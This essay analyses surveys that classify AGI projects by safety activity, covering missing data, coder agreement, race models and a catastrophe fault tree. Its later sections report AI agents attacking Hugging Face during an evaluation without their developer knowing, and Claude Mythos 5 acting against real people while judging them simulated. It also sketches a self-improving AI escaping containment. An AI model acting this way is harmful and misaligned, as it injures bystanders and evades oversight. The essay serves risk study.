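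The bounds are even wider for military connections. Nine projects are coded "yes" and 61 are unspecified, so the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 97%. Here Fitzgerald and colleagues do give a reason for treating "unspecified" as "no". They say that many of the 61 don't work on military applications and aren't at the kind of institution, such as an American university, that tends to have military ties.

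Missing information doesn't affect claims about what is visible. For example, a survey can report that eighteen projects have published evidence of safety work without assuming anything about the other 54, as long as the coders read the evidence correctly.

A better codebook would also record why a cell is blank. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 AI systems that can carry out tasks for users, separates "None found" (no public information) from "None" (confirmed absence) and "Not applicable". Its annotators found no information for 227 of 1,350 fields, or 17%. The 2020 safety codes have no equivalent of "None", so a project that confirmed it did no safety work, but didn't argue that the concerns were misguided, would have no obvious code.

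### Would another coder agree?

Even a filled cell may depend on who filled it. The usual check is to have two people code the same projects independently and count how often they agree. Raw agreement can be flattering, though, because coders who both use one code most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

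In the hypothetical example below, a second coder also classifies the 72 projects. The first coder's totals match the survey's, but the second coder's judgments are made up.

| First coder | Second coder: active | Moderate | Dismissive | Unspecified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 14 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 18 |
| Moderate | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Dismissive | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Unspecified | 1 | 3 | 2 | 32 | 38 |
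| Total | 16 | 12 | 4 | 40 | 72 |

The coders agree on the 54 projects along the diagonal, so pₒ = 54/72 = 0.75. For chance agreement, multiply the two coders' totals for each code, add the results and divide by 72²:

pₑ = (18 × 16 + 12 × 12 + 4 × 4 + 38 × 40) / 72² ≈ 0.38.

Kappa is therefore (0.75 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.60. The table also shows that the disagreement centers on "moderate", which a single figure for the whole column would not reveal. At least one coder used that label for 18 projects, but the coders agreed on only six of them.

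Whether 0.60 is good enough depends on the scale. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies cut-offs from Klaus Krippendorff, who devised a similar measure called alpha: 0.80 or more is reliable, 0.67 to 0.79 is tentative, and anything lower is unreliable. By that standard, the invented coders would need clearer rules.

These measures are unstable when a code is rare. If both coders called only the same four projects dismissive, kappa for "dismissive or not" would be 1. If the second coder then changed one of those four, kappa would fall to 0.85, even though the two still agreed on 71 of 72 projects. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) warns of the same problem with Krippendorff's alpha in samples of 100 texts, which are larger than the survey's sample of projects.

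Fitzgerald and colleagues give no figure for agreement between coders in their methods and results. They acknowledge that coders might differ somewhat, for example on whether a piece of code is related to AGI. Baum was the sole author of the 2017 survey, so he probably had no second set of codes to compare with his own. To measure agreement, two people who hadn't seen the published codes could recode a sample of 30 entries in a few days, because the 2020 survey prints the evidence for each project.

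The Foundation Model Transparency Index does report agreement between its coders. In every edition, two researchers independently decided whether each company earned the point for each indicator, then discussed their disagreements. The figures come from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

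| Edition | Decisions scored twice | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% |
| 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% |
| 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% |

For 2023, the researchers also report a kappa of 0.67. They call this "substantial" agreement, using Landis and Koch's scale, while Krippendorff's cut-offs would put it at the very bottom of the "tentative" range. For 2025, a rough calculation gives a kappa of about 0.75. This assumes that both scorers awarded points at a rate of around 31%, the average before companies replied.

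High agreement doesn't mean that the scores are right, because two careful people can agree that a company has disclosed nothing when neither has found the right document. In 2025, after the two scorers had settled their differences, the team sent each company its results. The companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points out of 100. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some of these changes added new information rather than correcting a mistake.

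### What the second survey changed in the first

The 2020 survey contains a different kind of check. While recoding Baum's projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded every code that changed and why.

| Attribute | The project changed | The rules changed | Error or oversight in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner countries | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Stated goals | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Type of institution | 3 | 1 | 0 |
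| Military connections | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Safety activity | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Open-source code | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lead country | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Size | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 6 |

With 45 projects and eight codes each, the 46 changes affected about 13% of the codes. (SingularityNET's lead country changed for two reasons, so the 46 changes may involve only 45 separate codes.) Just under half of the changes reflected something the projects had done. Anyone who compared the two published surveys and assumed that a different code meant the project had changed would therefore have been wrong slightly more than half the time.

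Size is the extreme case because all ten changes came from new rules, which replaced Baum's informal estimates with fixed ranges of staff numbers and removed "unspecified" as a size code. The safety column had as many corrected errors as real changes, so a trend there would have been mostly impossible to interpret without the audit.

Six errors in about 360 codes is a low rate, under 2%, but it is not comparable to a figure for agreement between independent coders. The second team, which included Baum, started from the existing codes. People tend to find fewer faults when they check an answer they can already see than when they have to produce their own, so six is best read as a minimum.

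### AI as searcher and second coder

Cost is the obvious reason to skip double coding, but AI has made double coding much cheaper. The best-documented trial in this field tested AI on searching for evidence. For six companies that didn't submit a report, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used both a manual search and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4, which was limited to the same kinds of source.

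On average, for each company, the agent missed information that people had found on 8 of the 100 indicators and found information that people had missed on 13. People did better on indicators about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, where the answer tends to be deep in one long document. The agent did better on how companies distribute and monitor their models, where the facts are spread across many pages. For Alibaba, it added information on 14 of these distribution and monitoring indicators.

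The agent also offered material that looked relevant but wasn't, a mistake people rarely made. Recognizing this material often took an expert. The team concluded that agents should assist human searchers rather than replace them, which was reasonable for the models of 2025. Newer agents probably search better, but someone would have to repeat the comparison to know by how much.

Surveys done entirely by hand can also miss information. A specialist team that spent weeks on six well-known companies still overlooked relevant information on about an eighth of the indicators. Fitzgerald's team covered 72 projects, many of them obscure, and presumably left some of their 38 blanks on safety because they didn't find the relevant documents.

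Coding the evidence is a separate task, and language models have had mixed results at it. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Dunivin in which GPT-4 reached a kappa of at least 0.60 on eight of nine codes for historical and social material. It also cites a 2026 experiment in which having models check their own and each other's work raised kappa by 58% over an unchecked baseline. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), which is closer to the subject of AGI surveys, reports much less encouraging results. A language model scored how closely pairs of AI safety documents matched on topics such as testing and education. The human annotators mostly agreed with one another, but the model's scores differed from theirs by an average of one to two points on a five-point scale. The researchers recommend using the model to draft summaries for people to check.

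What a model's match with human coders shows also depends on who those coders are. The three coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* received no training and never met to resolve their differences, so doing as well as they did doesn't show that a model can replace a trained team. People also often disagree about a code, so a model can differ from the majority and still be right. *Agreement Is Not Quality* therefore has experts judge human and AI codes without knowing which are which, instead of treating the human codes as correct.

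Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) uses three language models to label each part of a model's documentation as detailed, mentioned or absent, and takes the majority label. If each were right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). If they always erred together, the majority would be right only 90% of the time. All three read the same retrieved documents, so when the search misses a page, they are all likely to label the information absent.

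At present, AI would probably be most useful to a survey like GCRI's as a second coder that hasn't seen the first coder's answers. A person could then review only the disagreements, and the survey could publish a kappa for each attribute. Using models from more than one company would be wise, because readers may otherwise suspect bias towards a model's developer. The transparency team used an Anthropic model to look for evidence about Anthropic, among other companies, though nothing suggests that this biased the results.

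### Do the clusters hold up?

Errors and blanks matter most when a survey reports patterns across several attributes, because each group contains only a few projects. In their summary of the 2020 survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues describe three clusters:

- corporate projects with humanitarian goals that are active on safety
- academic projects with intellectualist goals that are not active on safety
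- small private corporations with a range of goals that are not active on safety

Baum had already described the first two clusters in 2017. He wrote in his abstract that academic projects are less likely to be active on safety and that corporate projects are more likely to be.

The published counts combine active and moderate projects into a single "engaged" group of 30. AGi3, which was coded from one remark in an interview, counts as much in this group as DeepMind. The comparisons below leave out projects with mixed goals or two types of institution.

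| Group | Engaged on safety | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Purely humanitarian goals | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Purely intellectualist goals | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| Purely corporate | 19 of 42 | 45% |
| Purely academic | 5 of 13 | 38% |

The gap in safety engagement between companies and universities is so small that one project could reverse it. ANSNA, at Temple University, is coded as unspecified on safety. According to its entry, its creator works for Pei Wang, who has discussed the ethics of AGI, and may share Wang's views. If a coder had counted that as engagement, the academic share would be 6 of 13, or 46%, slightly above the corporate share. Baum had already made a mistake of this size with Leabra, another academic project.

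The gap between humanitarian and intellectualist projects is larger, at 19 percentage points, but it would close if two more intellectualist projects were engaged. If every humanitarian project with no information on engagement were engaged, and no such intellectualist project were, the gap would grow to as much as 64 points. Under the opposite assumption, intellectualist projects would be up to 45 points ahead.

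Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce such a gap. There are 31 projects in the two goal groups, and 15 of them are engaged. Imagine dealing out the 15 "engaged" labels at random. The probability that exactly x of them land on the 20 humanitarian projects is

P(x) = C(20, x) × C(11, 15 − x) / C(31, 15),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For the actual result, x = 11, this is about 0.18. Adding up the probabilities of every outcome that is no more likely than that one gives p ≈ 0.46. Random labels would therefore produce a split at least this unusual nearly half the time. The same calculation for corporate and academic projects gives p ≈ 0.76.

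People usually use a significance test to judge whether a pattern in a sample would also appear in the population it came from. This survey tried to include every project. If its 72 projects are the whole population, there is no sampling error, and humanitarian projects were more engaged in 2020, as far as the coders could tell. The test is still useful for deciding whether the gap needs an explanation, or whether to expect the same of the next project. At p ≈ 0.46, the gap gives little reason to expect a new project to follow the pattern.

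A high p-value also doesn't show that goals and safety are unrelated, because with groups this small the test can detect only very large differences. If just 2 of the 11 intellectualist projects had been engaged, the result would still not have been significant at the conventional 5% level. The test also treats every code as correct and every blank as a "no", so it doesn't account for the two most important problems here, disagreement between coders and missing information.

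The link between academic institutions and intellectualist goals is much stronger. Twelve of the 15 academic projects (80%) state intellectualist goals, compared with 14 of the other 57 (25%; Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.0001). Some of this difference may come from the coding, because the goal code partly repeats the institution code when goals are coded from evidence such as ACT-R's purely academic website. But it would take many such cases to explain a gap this large. The first two clusters therefore mainly reflect a link between institutions and goals, and the survey gives little reason to include safety in that link.

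The third cluster is weaker still. Its members have no common goal, and their similarity on safety mostly reflects missing information. Private corporations, small projects and projects not known to be engaged are each common in the survey. If these three attributes were unrelated, about nine projects would still have all of them (72 × 39/72 × 30/72 × 42/72), so a group of roughly that size could arise by chance.

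Finding the same clusters in both surveys is weaker confirmation than it appears, since 33 of the 72 projects are in both and most kept their codes. Some patterns could also appear by chance. Seven attributes make 21 pairs, so even if none were related, about one pair would be expected to pass a 5% test. The 39 newly listed projects would be a fairer test of the 2017 clusters, because Baum hadn't seen those projects when he described the pattern.

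Fitzgerald and colleagues cite the academic cluster in support of review boards for risky university research, an argument these results weaken. Such boards may well be a good idea, since only 5 of the 13 purely academic projects showed any engagement. But companies did hardly better by the same measure, so the data don't favour starting with universities.

### Getting past public statements

A few interviews with randomly chosen projects could greatly reduce the uncertainty from missing information, which more coding of the same web pages won't supply. Suppose someone interviewed 15 of the 38 unspecified projects and learned that three were active on safety. Applying that 20% to all 38 would give a rough estimate of 36% for the whole field, which would be far more useful than a range from 25% to 78%.

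Getting developers to answer is difficult. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that 23% of developers responded in some form when asked for comments, and only 4 of 30 said anything substantive. Microsoft and Baidu, which both have projects in the 2020 survey, declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index. One company said it was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. If companies with little to show are more likely to refuse, interviews will make the field look better than it is.

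Evaluators who work inside a company can see information that it doesn't publish. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within a scope agreed in advance, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

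METR now has people in two rival companies, so it may be able to compare their practices in ways no outsider could. A coder who uses such reports should record the agreed scope as well as the findings. If the evaluator wasn't asked to look at security, for example, the security cell stays blank.

Once a company has a legal duty to publish a safety framework, a coder who can't find one has good grounds for writing "no" instead of "unspecified". California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish these frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. An Illinois law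 that also takes effect in 2027 will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

A framework that satisfies the law may still contain little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A column that records only whether a framework exists would still give all twelve companies the same code.

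Inside access and disclosure laws also reach only the largest developers, about which a good deal is already public. Most projects on the 2020 list have 15 or fewer staff, so they are too small to meet New York's revenue threshold and unlikely to attract a resident evaluator. Writing to these projects and asking is still the easiest way to replace "unspecified" with an answer.

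## What a classification can say about risk

Even if every project answered every question, the table would not show how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who learns that 18 of 72 projects are active on safety and concludes that AGI is dangerous is assuming that safety activity makes a catastrophe less likely and that the other 54 projects have a real chance of building AGI. The survey can't confirm either assumption, so Fitzgerald and colleagues rely on two models from earlier work, one of a race between projects and one of the conditions that would have to combine to produce a catastrophe.

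### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is

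score = c − s.

The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only that team's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. With e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ determines how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

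Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be more dangerous by ε. At equilibrium the gain equals the loss:

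s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n).

If µ/(e × n) is above 1, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e × n), which rises with the number of teams (n) and with enmity (e).

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information). The table applies all three formulas to six cases.

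| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Risk, no information | Risk, private | Risk, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Lower enmity never increases the risk. Adding teams usually does, but the last two rows show an exception. When teams know only their own capability and µ is high, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%. Only weak teams skimp on safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

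When capabilities are public, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second-placed team. It sets its safety level at that lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A very capable team with a close rival therefore takes few precautions. This is why the danger is greater when projects have similar capabilities, a result that Fitzgerald's team cite.

The model also spreads capability evenly between teams. Only four of the 2020 projects were large, and if capability was as uneven as size, most of the 72 had no real chance of building AGI first. In the no-information case with e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is 50% with four teams and 97% with 72. A count of projects is therefore a poor value for n unless it excludes those with no real chance.

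### Could a survey make the race more dangerous?

Fitzgerald and colleagues report the model's results on the number of teams, their rivalry and their similarity, but not its result on information. According to the abstract of the paper presenting the model, the danger increases as teams know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. The model's formulas support only the weaker claim that complete ignorance is never more dangerous than private or public information. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low, as in the table's fourth row.

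A survey that revealed each project's capability could therefore do harm. The two GCRI surveys probably did little harm, because they used sources any rival could read and recorded size instead of capability. A new survey with a capability column would bring the field closer to the public case, though for the leading companies it would mostly repeat test scores that are already public. An accurate estimate of an unreleased model's abilities would be more sensitive, since a leading company could learn from it that its lead is smaller than it thought.

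Publishing can also reduce the danger. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, and warn that secrecy can hinder trust. The teams in their model infer one another's precautions by working out what a rational rival would do. A real company might overestimate its rivals' recklessness and skip precautions needlessly, and a survey of safety activity could correct that mistake. It would make sense to publish evidence about precautions and give regulators estimates of unreleased models' capabilities in confidence.

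Fitzgerald and colleagues think that a risky race may be avoidable, partly because many projects share staff, parent organisations or technology. In the model's terms, they infer low enmity. But shared staff could also spread news of each project's progress. Whether that reduces risk depends on the values of e and µ, which the survey doesn't measure.

Other race models would need different columns. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that Armstrong's model gives every firm a payoff of 0 after a disaster, which assumes that a disaster harms them all equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on the developer that ignores safety. The number of steps needed to reach the goal also matters in that model, but no survey of projects records how many steps remain.

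In the game modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players deploy early no matter how large the shared catastrophe would be. If real developers behave like that, a project that acknowledges the dangers of AGI will race as hard as one that dismisses them, and the survey's "moderate" code won't help predict which projects race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a developer's own interest, partly because one developer's racing makes its opponents more likely to race too.

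### Six conditions for a catastrophe

The race model uses a single probability to cover everything between a lack of precautions and a disaster. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, break that probability down. They study one kind of disaster, in which an AI improves itself until it is superintelligent, gains the power to dominate the world and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. They use a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a failure and works back to the events that could combine to cause it. Engineers use fault trees to study accidents at nuclear power plants.

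Six conditions must all hold for this catastrophe to happen. The table matches them with the attributes in a survey like GCRI's.

| Condition | What a survey could contribute | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | nothing | an answer from computer science |
| A project creates the "seed" AI that starts the process | number, size, institution and country of projects | whether anyone's technical approach works |
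| Containment fails | safety activity, if coders record containment plans | how fast the AI would improve and whether it could escape |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | safety activity; the goals developers plan to give the AI | whether their methods work |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | nothing | how its goals would change as it improved |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals | almost nothing | whether anyone could deter a superintelligence |

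Because all six must hold, the probability of catastrophe is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆,

where each p is the probability of one condition, given that the earlier ones hold. If every p were 0.9, P would be 53%. If every p were 0.5, it would be 1.6%. Someone who knew four of the values exactly could still be badly wrong about P, and a survey doesn't supply even one. It can offer evidence about whether a particular p is higher or lower than one might have thought.

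Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities themselves, because many of the quantities were too uncertain. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a similar problem in other work on catastrophic AI risk. Analysts have described how harm could come about, but their accounts are hard to use directly to choose between precautions or set a limit on acceptable risk.

The fault tree shows how little the code "active on safety" establishes. Barrett and Baum list four specific ways in which an attempt to give an AI safe goals can fail, plus a catch-all for anything else:

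- nobody makes the attempt
- the theory behind it is wrong
- the developers implement it badly
- an adversary interferes, such as a rival team or a rogue employee

Any one of these is enough to make the attempt fail. A project's safety paper is evidence against the first, but it doesn't change the code if its theory is wrong or the engineers never use it.

The tree also covers a seed AI that is worse than people at most things but unusually good at coding and AI research, which might be enough to start recursive self-improvement. GCRI's list of AGI projects might leave out a company that built only an automated AI researcher, because its work would be too narrow.

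The same attribute can imply more risk in one of the two models and less in the other. In the race model with public information, a close rival makes the leader less careful. In Barrett and Baum's model, one AI may be able to stop another from taking control, which they call AI enforcement, so several projects of similar strength could help with containment. They add that this depends on the AIs being able and motivated to stop one another, and that the first to gain an advantage might keep it. Anyone who finds the leading developers close together should explain which effect they expect to be stronger.

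### Nine careful projects out of ten

Imagine a survey of ten projects that finds nine careful and one careless. "Ninety percent of projects are careful" sounds reassuring. But suppose the careless project has an 80% chance of building AGI first, and the nine careful ones share the remaining 20%. Suppose also that a careful project would cause a disaster 5% of the time if it came first, and the careless one 50% of the time. If only the first AGI matters and somebody does build one,

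risk = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + p₁₀d₁₀,

where p is now a project's chance of being first and d is its chance of causing a disaster if it is first. The careful projects contribute 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% and the careless one contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, for a total of 41%.

Someone who relied on the headcount would in effect give each project a 10% chance of being first and estimate the risk at 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 9.5%, less than a quarter of the correct figure. If the careless project had only a 2% chance of being first, the risk would be 5.9%. The survey result would be "90% careful" in all three cases.

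By this calculation, a regulator should start with the careless project. Halving that project's chance of causing a disaster would cut the total risk from 41% to 21%, while making the nine careful projects perfectly safe would cut it only to 40%.

Headcounts can also make the risk look higher than it is. In the 2020 survey, a quarter of the projects were active on safety, including DeepMind and OpenAI. If those two had a combined 50% chance of building AGI first, then the active projects together had at least a 50% chance, twice their share of the headcount. The likely winners could therefore have been active on safety even though most projects were not.

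But the values of p and d are not independent, because precautions take time. Suppose a careful leader has an 80% chance of being first and a 5% chance of disaster, while a careless rival has a 20% chance of being first and a 50% chance of disaster. The total risk is 14%. If the leader adds precautions that cut its own chance of disaster to 2% but also reduce its chance of being first to 60%, the total rises to 21% (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.5), even though the only project that changed became safer. A survey that recorded these precautions as progress would be right about the leader but would miss the rise in total risk.

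All these numbers are invented, and real values of d would be very hard to find. The capability measures described earlier give some idea of who is ahead, but they cover only tested models. A rough ranking of projects by p × d may be enough, since a regulator deciding whom to inspect first doesn't need to know whether the total is 10% or 40%.

### If every project can cause harm

Coming first may not matter for some dangers. Several companies could each release a model that helps with a cyberattack, or each lose control of a system. If project i causes a disaster with probability hᵢ over some period, and the projects fail independently, the chance of at least one disaster is

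risk = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h₁₀).

Suppose all ten projects in the example eventually build dangerous systems, with h at 5% for each careful project and 50% for the careless one. The risk is then 1 − 0.95⁹ × 0.5, or about 68%. Replacing the careless project with another careful one lowers this only to 40%. Ten careful projects are then about as dangerous together as the original race with its careless favourite, because any of them could go wrong. The number of projects matters more here than in a race, and so do small projects, provided they can build something dangerous at all.

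Independence is a strong assumption. If all nine careful projects shared a flawed safety method, so that either all of them failed or none did, the total would be about 52% (1 − 0.95 × 0.5) instead of 68%. The shared flaw lowers the chance of at least one disaster in this calculation, but it also means that nine projects could fail at once. Fitzgerald and colleagues treat links between projects mainly as a sign of cooperation, but links through shared code or technology could also be a sign of shared weaknesses.

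### Safety activity and capability go together

Comparing the records of developers that do more safety work with those that do less may not show whether safety activity reduces d, because the developers most active on safety are also among the most capable. Anthropic and OpenAI have the two highest grades in the Future of Life Institute's latest index, and their models are at or near the top of Epoch AI's capability ranking. Large companies can afford both safety and capability work. A developer also has more reason to test for dangerous abilities once its models might have them, and some safety research makes models more useful.

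Capability is a confounder here because it affects both safety activity and the chance of an incident. The hypothetical figures below show how it can distort a comparison. In both groups, safety activity halves the chance of a serious incident.

| Developers | Active on safety | Not active |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable | 4 developers, 20% chance each | 1 developer, 40% chance |
| Less capable | 1 developer, 1% chance | 4 developers, 2% chance each |
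| Average | 16.2% | 9.6% |

Developers that are active on safety have more incidents on average because most of them have models that can do more damage, so the averages don't show that safety activity makes incidents more likely. Comparing developers at the same level of capability would remove this problem, but the most capable group is small and all of its members have some kind of safety programme.

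Two incidents in 2026 show how hard it is to judge risk from a project's classification. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The same month, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people uninvolved in the test, though AISI (2026) reported no real-world harm.

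Within weeks of the Safety Index's cut-off date for evidence, each of its two highest-graded companies had a model involved in a serious incident. A high rank in the index therefore doesn't show that a company's systems are under control, and even the top grade was only a C+. In OpenAI's case, the company didn't know about the attack by its agents while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Counting papers or policies would have missed this failure of practice.

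Both incidents happened during evaluations of the models' cyber abilities, and testing for dangerous abilities is itself a safety activity. A developer that never ran or allowed such tests could not have had these incidents, but its customers might be the first to discover what its models would do. The incidents therefore don't show that safety activity is useless or harmful.

The test conditions also make it hard to judge Anthropic's precautions as a whole. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and that the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models were off. The result is therefore better evidence of how the model behaves without those safeguards, and of AISI's own security, than of what a customer would encounter.

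In its first account, in August, AISI could not be certain how far the model thought it was in a simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) later found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated but gave invalid justifications. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even though the model reasoned this way. That seems right, because a model that can convince itself that a real person is fictional is dangerous outside a test too.

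Models from other companies showed similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. In this one comparison, the company with the best overall safety grade had the model that behaved worst. Greater capability may be part of the reason, but we can't tell how much from a few models.

Incidents elsewhere make it still harder to use these two as a test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more, across all the major AI companies. Having had an incident therefore doesn't distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. A rate might, but the available figures aren't comparable. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 test runs, while about 700 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the attack. The tasks and conditions differed too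 much for these numbers to show which company's models are safer.

Public knowledge of incidents also depends on who looks for them and who publishes. OpenAI invited outsiders in and shared more than a thousand transcripts with them. METR acknowledges that its investigators worried about discouraging companies from granting such access again, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. If each disclosure counts against a developer, the most secretive developer will appear to have the best record.

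A survey based on public sources would also have missed the model that was the main driver of the attack. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies it as an internal research prototype that the company never meant to release, so the material OpenAI published about its products would not have revealed that it existed.

To test fairly whether safety activity predicts risk, researchers would need to give models of similar capability the same tasks under the same conditions, and count incidents at every developer, including those that would prefer not to report them. Mandatory incident reporting would help with the count. Until someone has such data, coders should describe safety activity as something a developer does, not as a measure of how safe the developer is.

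### Uses that need no estimate of risk

Much of what a regulator wants from a classification doesn't depend on p or d. For example, someone drafting an international agreement needs to know where the projects are. In 2020, an agreement between the United States, Britain and Switzerland would have covered the lead countries of all four large projects.

Barrett and Baum's fault tree can also guide action without any numbers, because each condition in it is a possible place to intervene. They propose review boards that could stop a risky project, redirect its funding or require it to have a containment plan, much as the US health department reviews dangerous biomedical research. A board can review only the projects it knows about, so it would need a list of them. Barrett and Baum warn that a board could overlook secret projects, and that one country's board may have no power over research in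 another.

Classifications can also show which companies lag on safety. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A legislator can ask xAI about that without first estimating its chance of building AGI, and the company can answer by naming the team. Such a finding is more useful than an overall grade because it tells the company what to fix. The institute gives each company advice of this kind, such as asking Google DeepMind to make clear which internal body can stop a deployment without executives' agreement.

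Repeating a classification with the same rules shows whether companies act on the advice. If Google DeepMind names such a body next year, a coder can record the change, even though nobody can calculate how much it reduces risk. Repeating the classification would also show whether a company had quietly dropped a commitment, which may matter more.

Specific findings can also point to a weakness that the overall grade does not show. In July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face, the institute published its advice that OpenAI should assess the risks of using models internally before their use becomes widespread, not afterwards. The institute had thus identified that OpenAI took precautions too late with unreleased models inside the company, although the index could not have predicted the attack, which happened during an evaluation and not in everyday use by staff.
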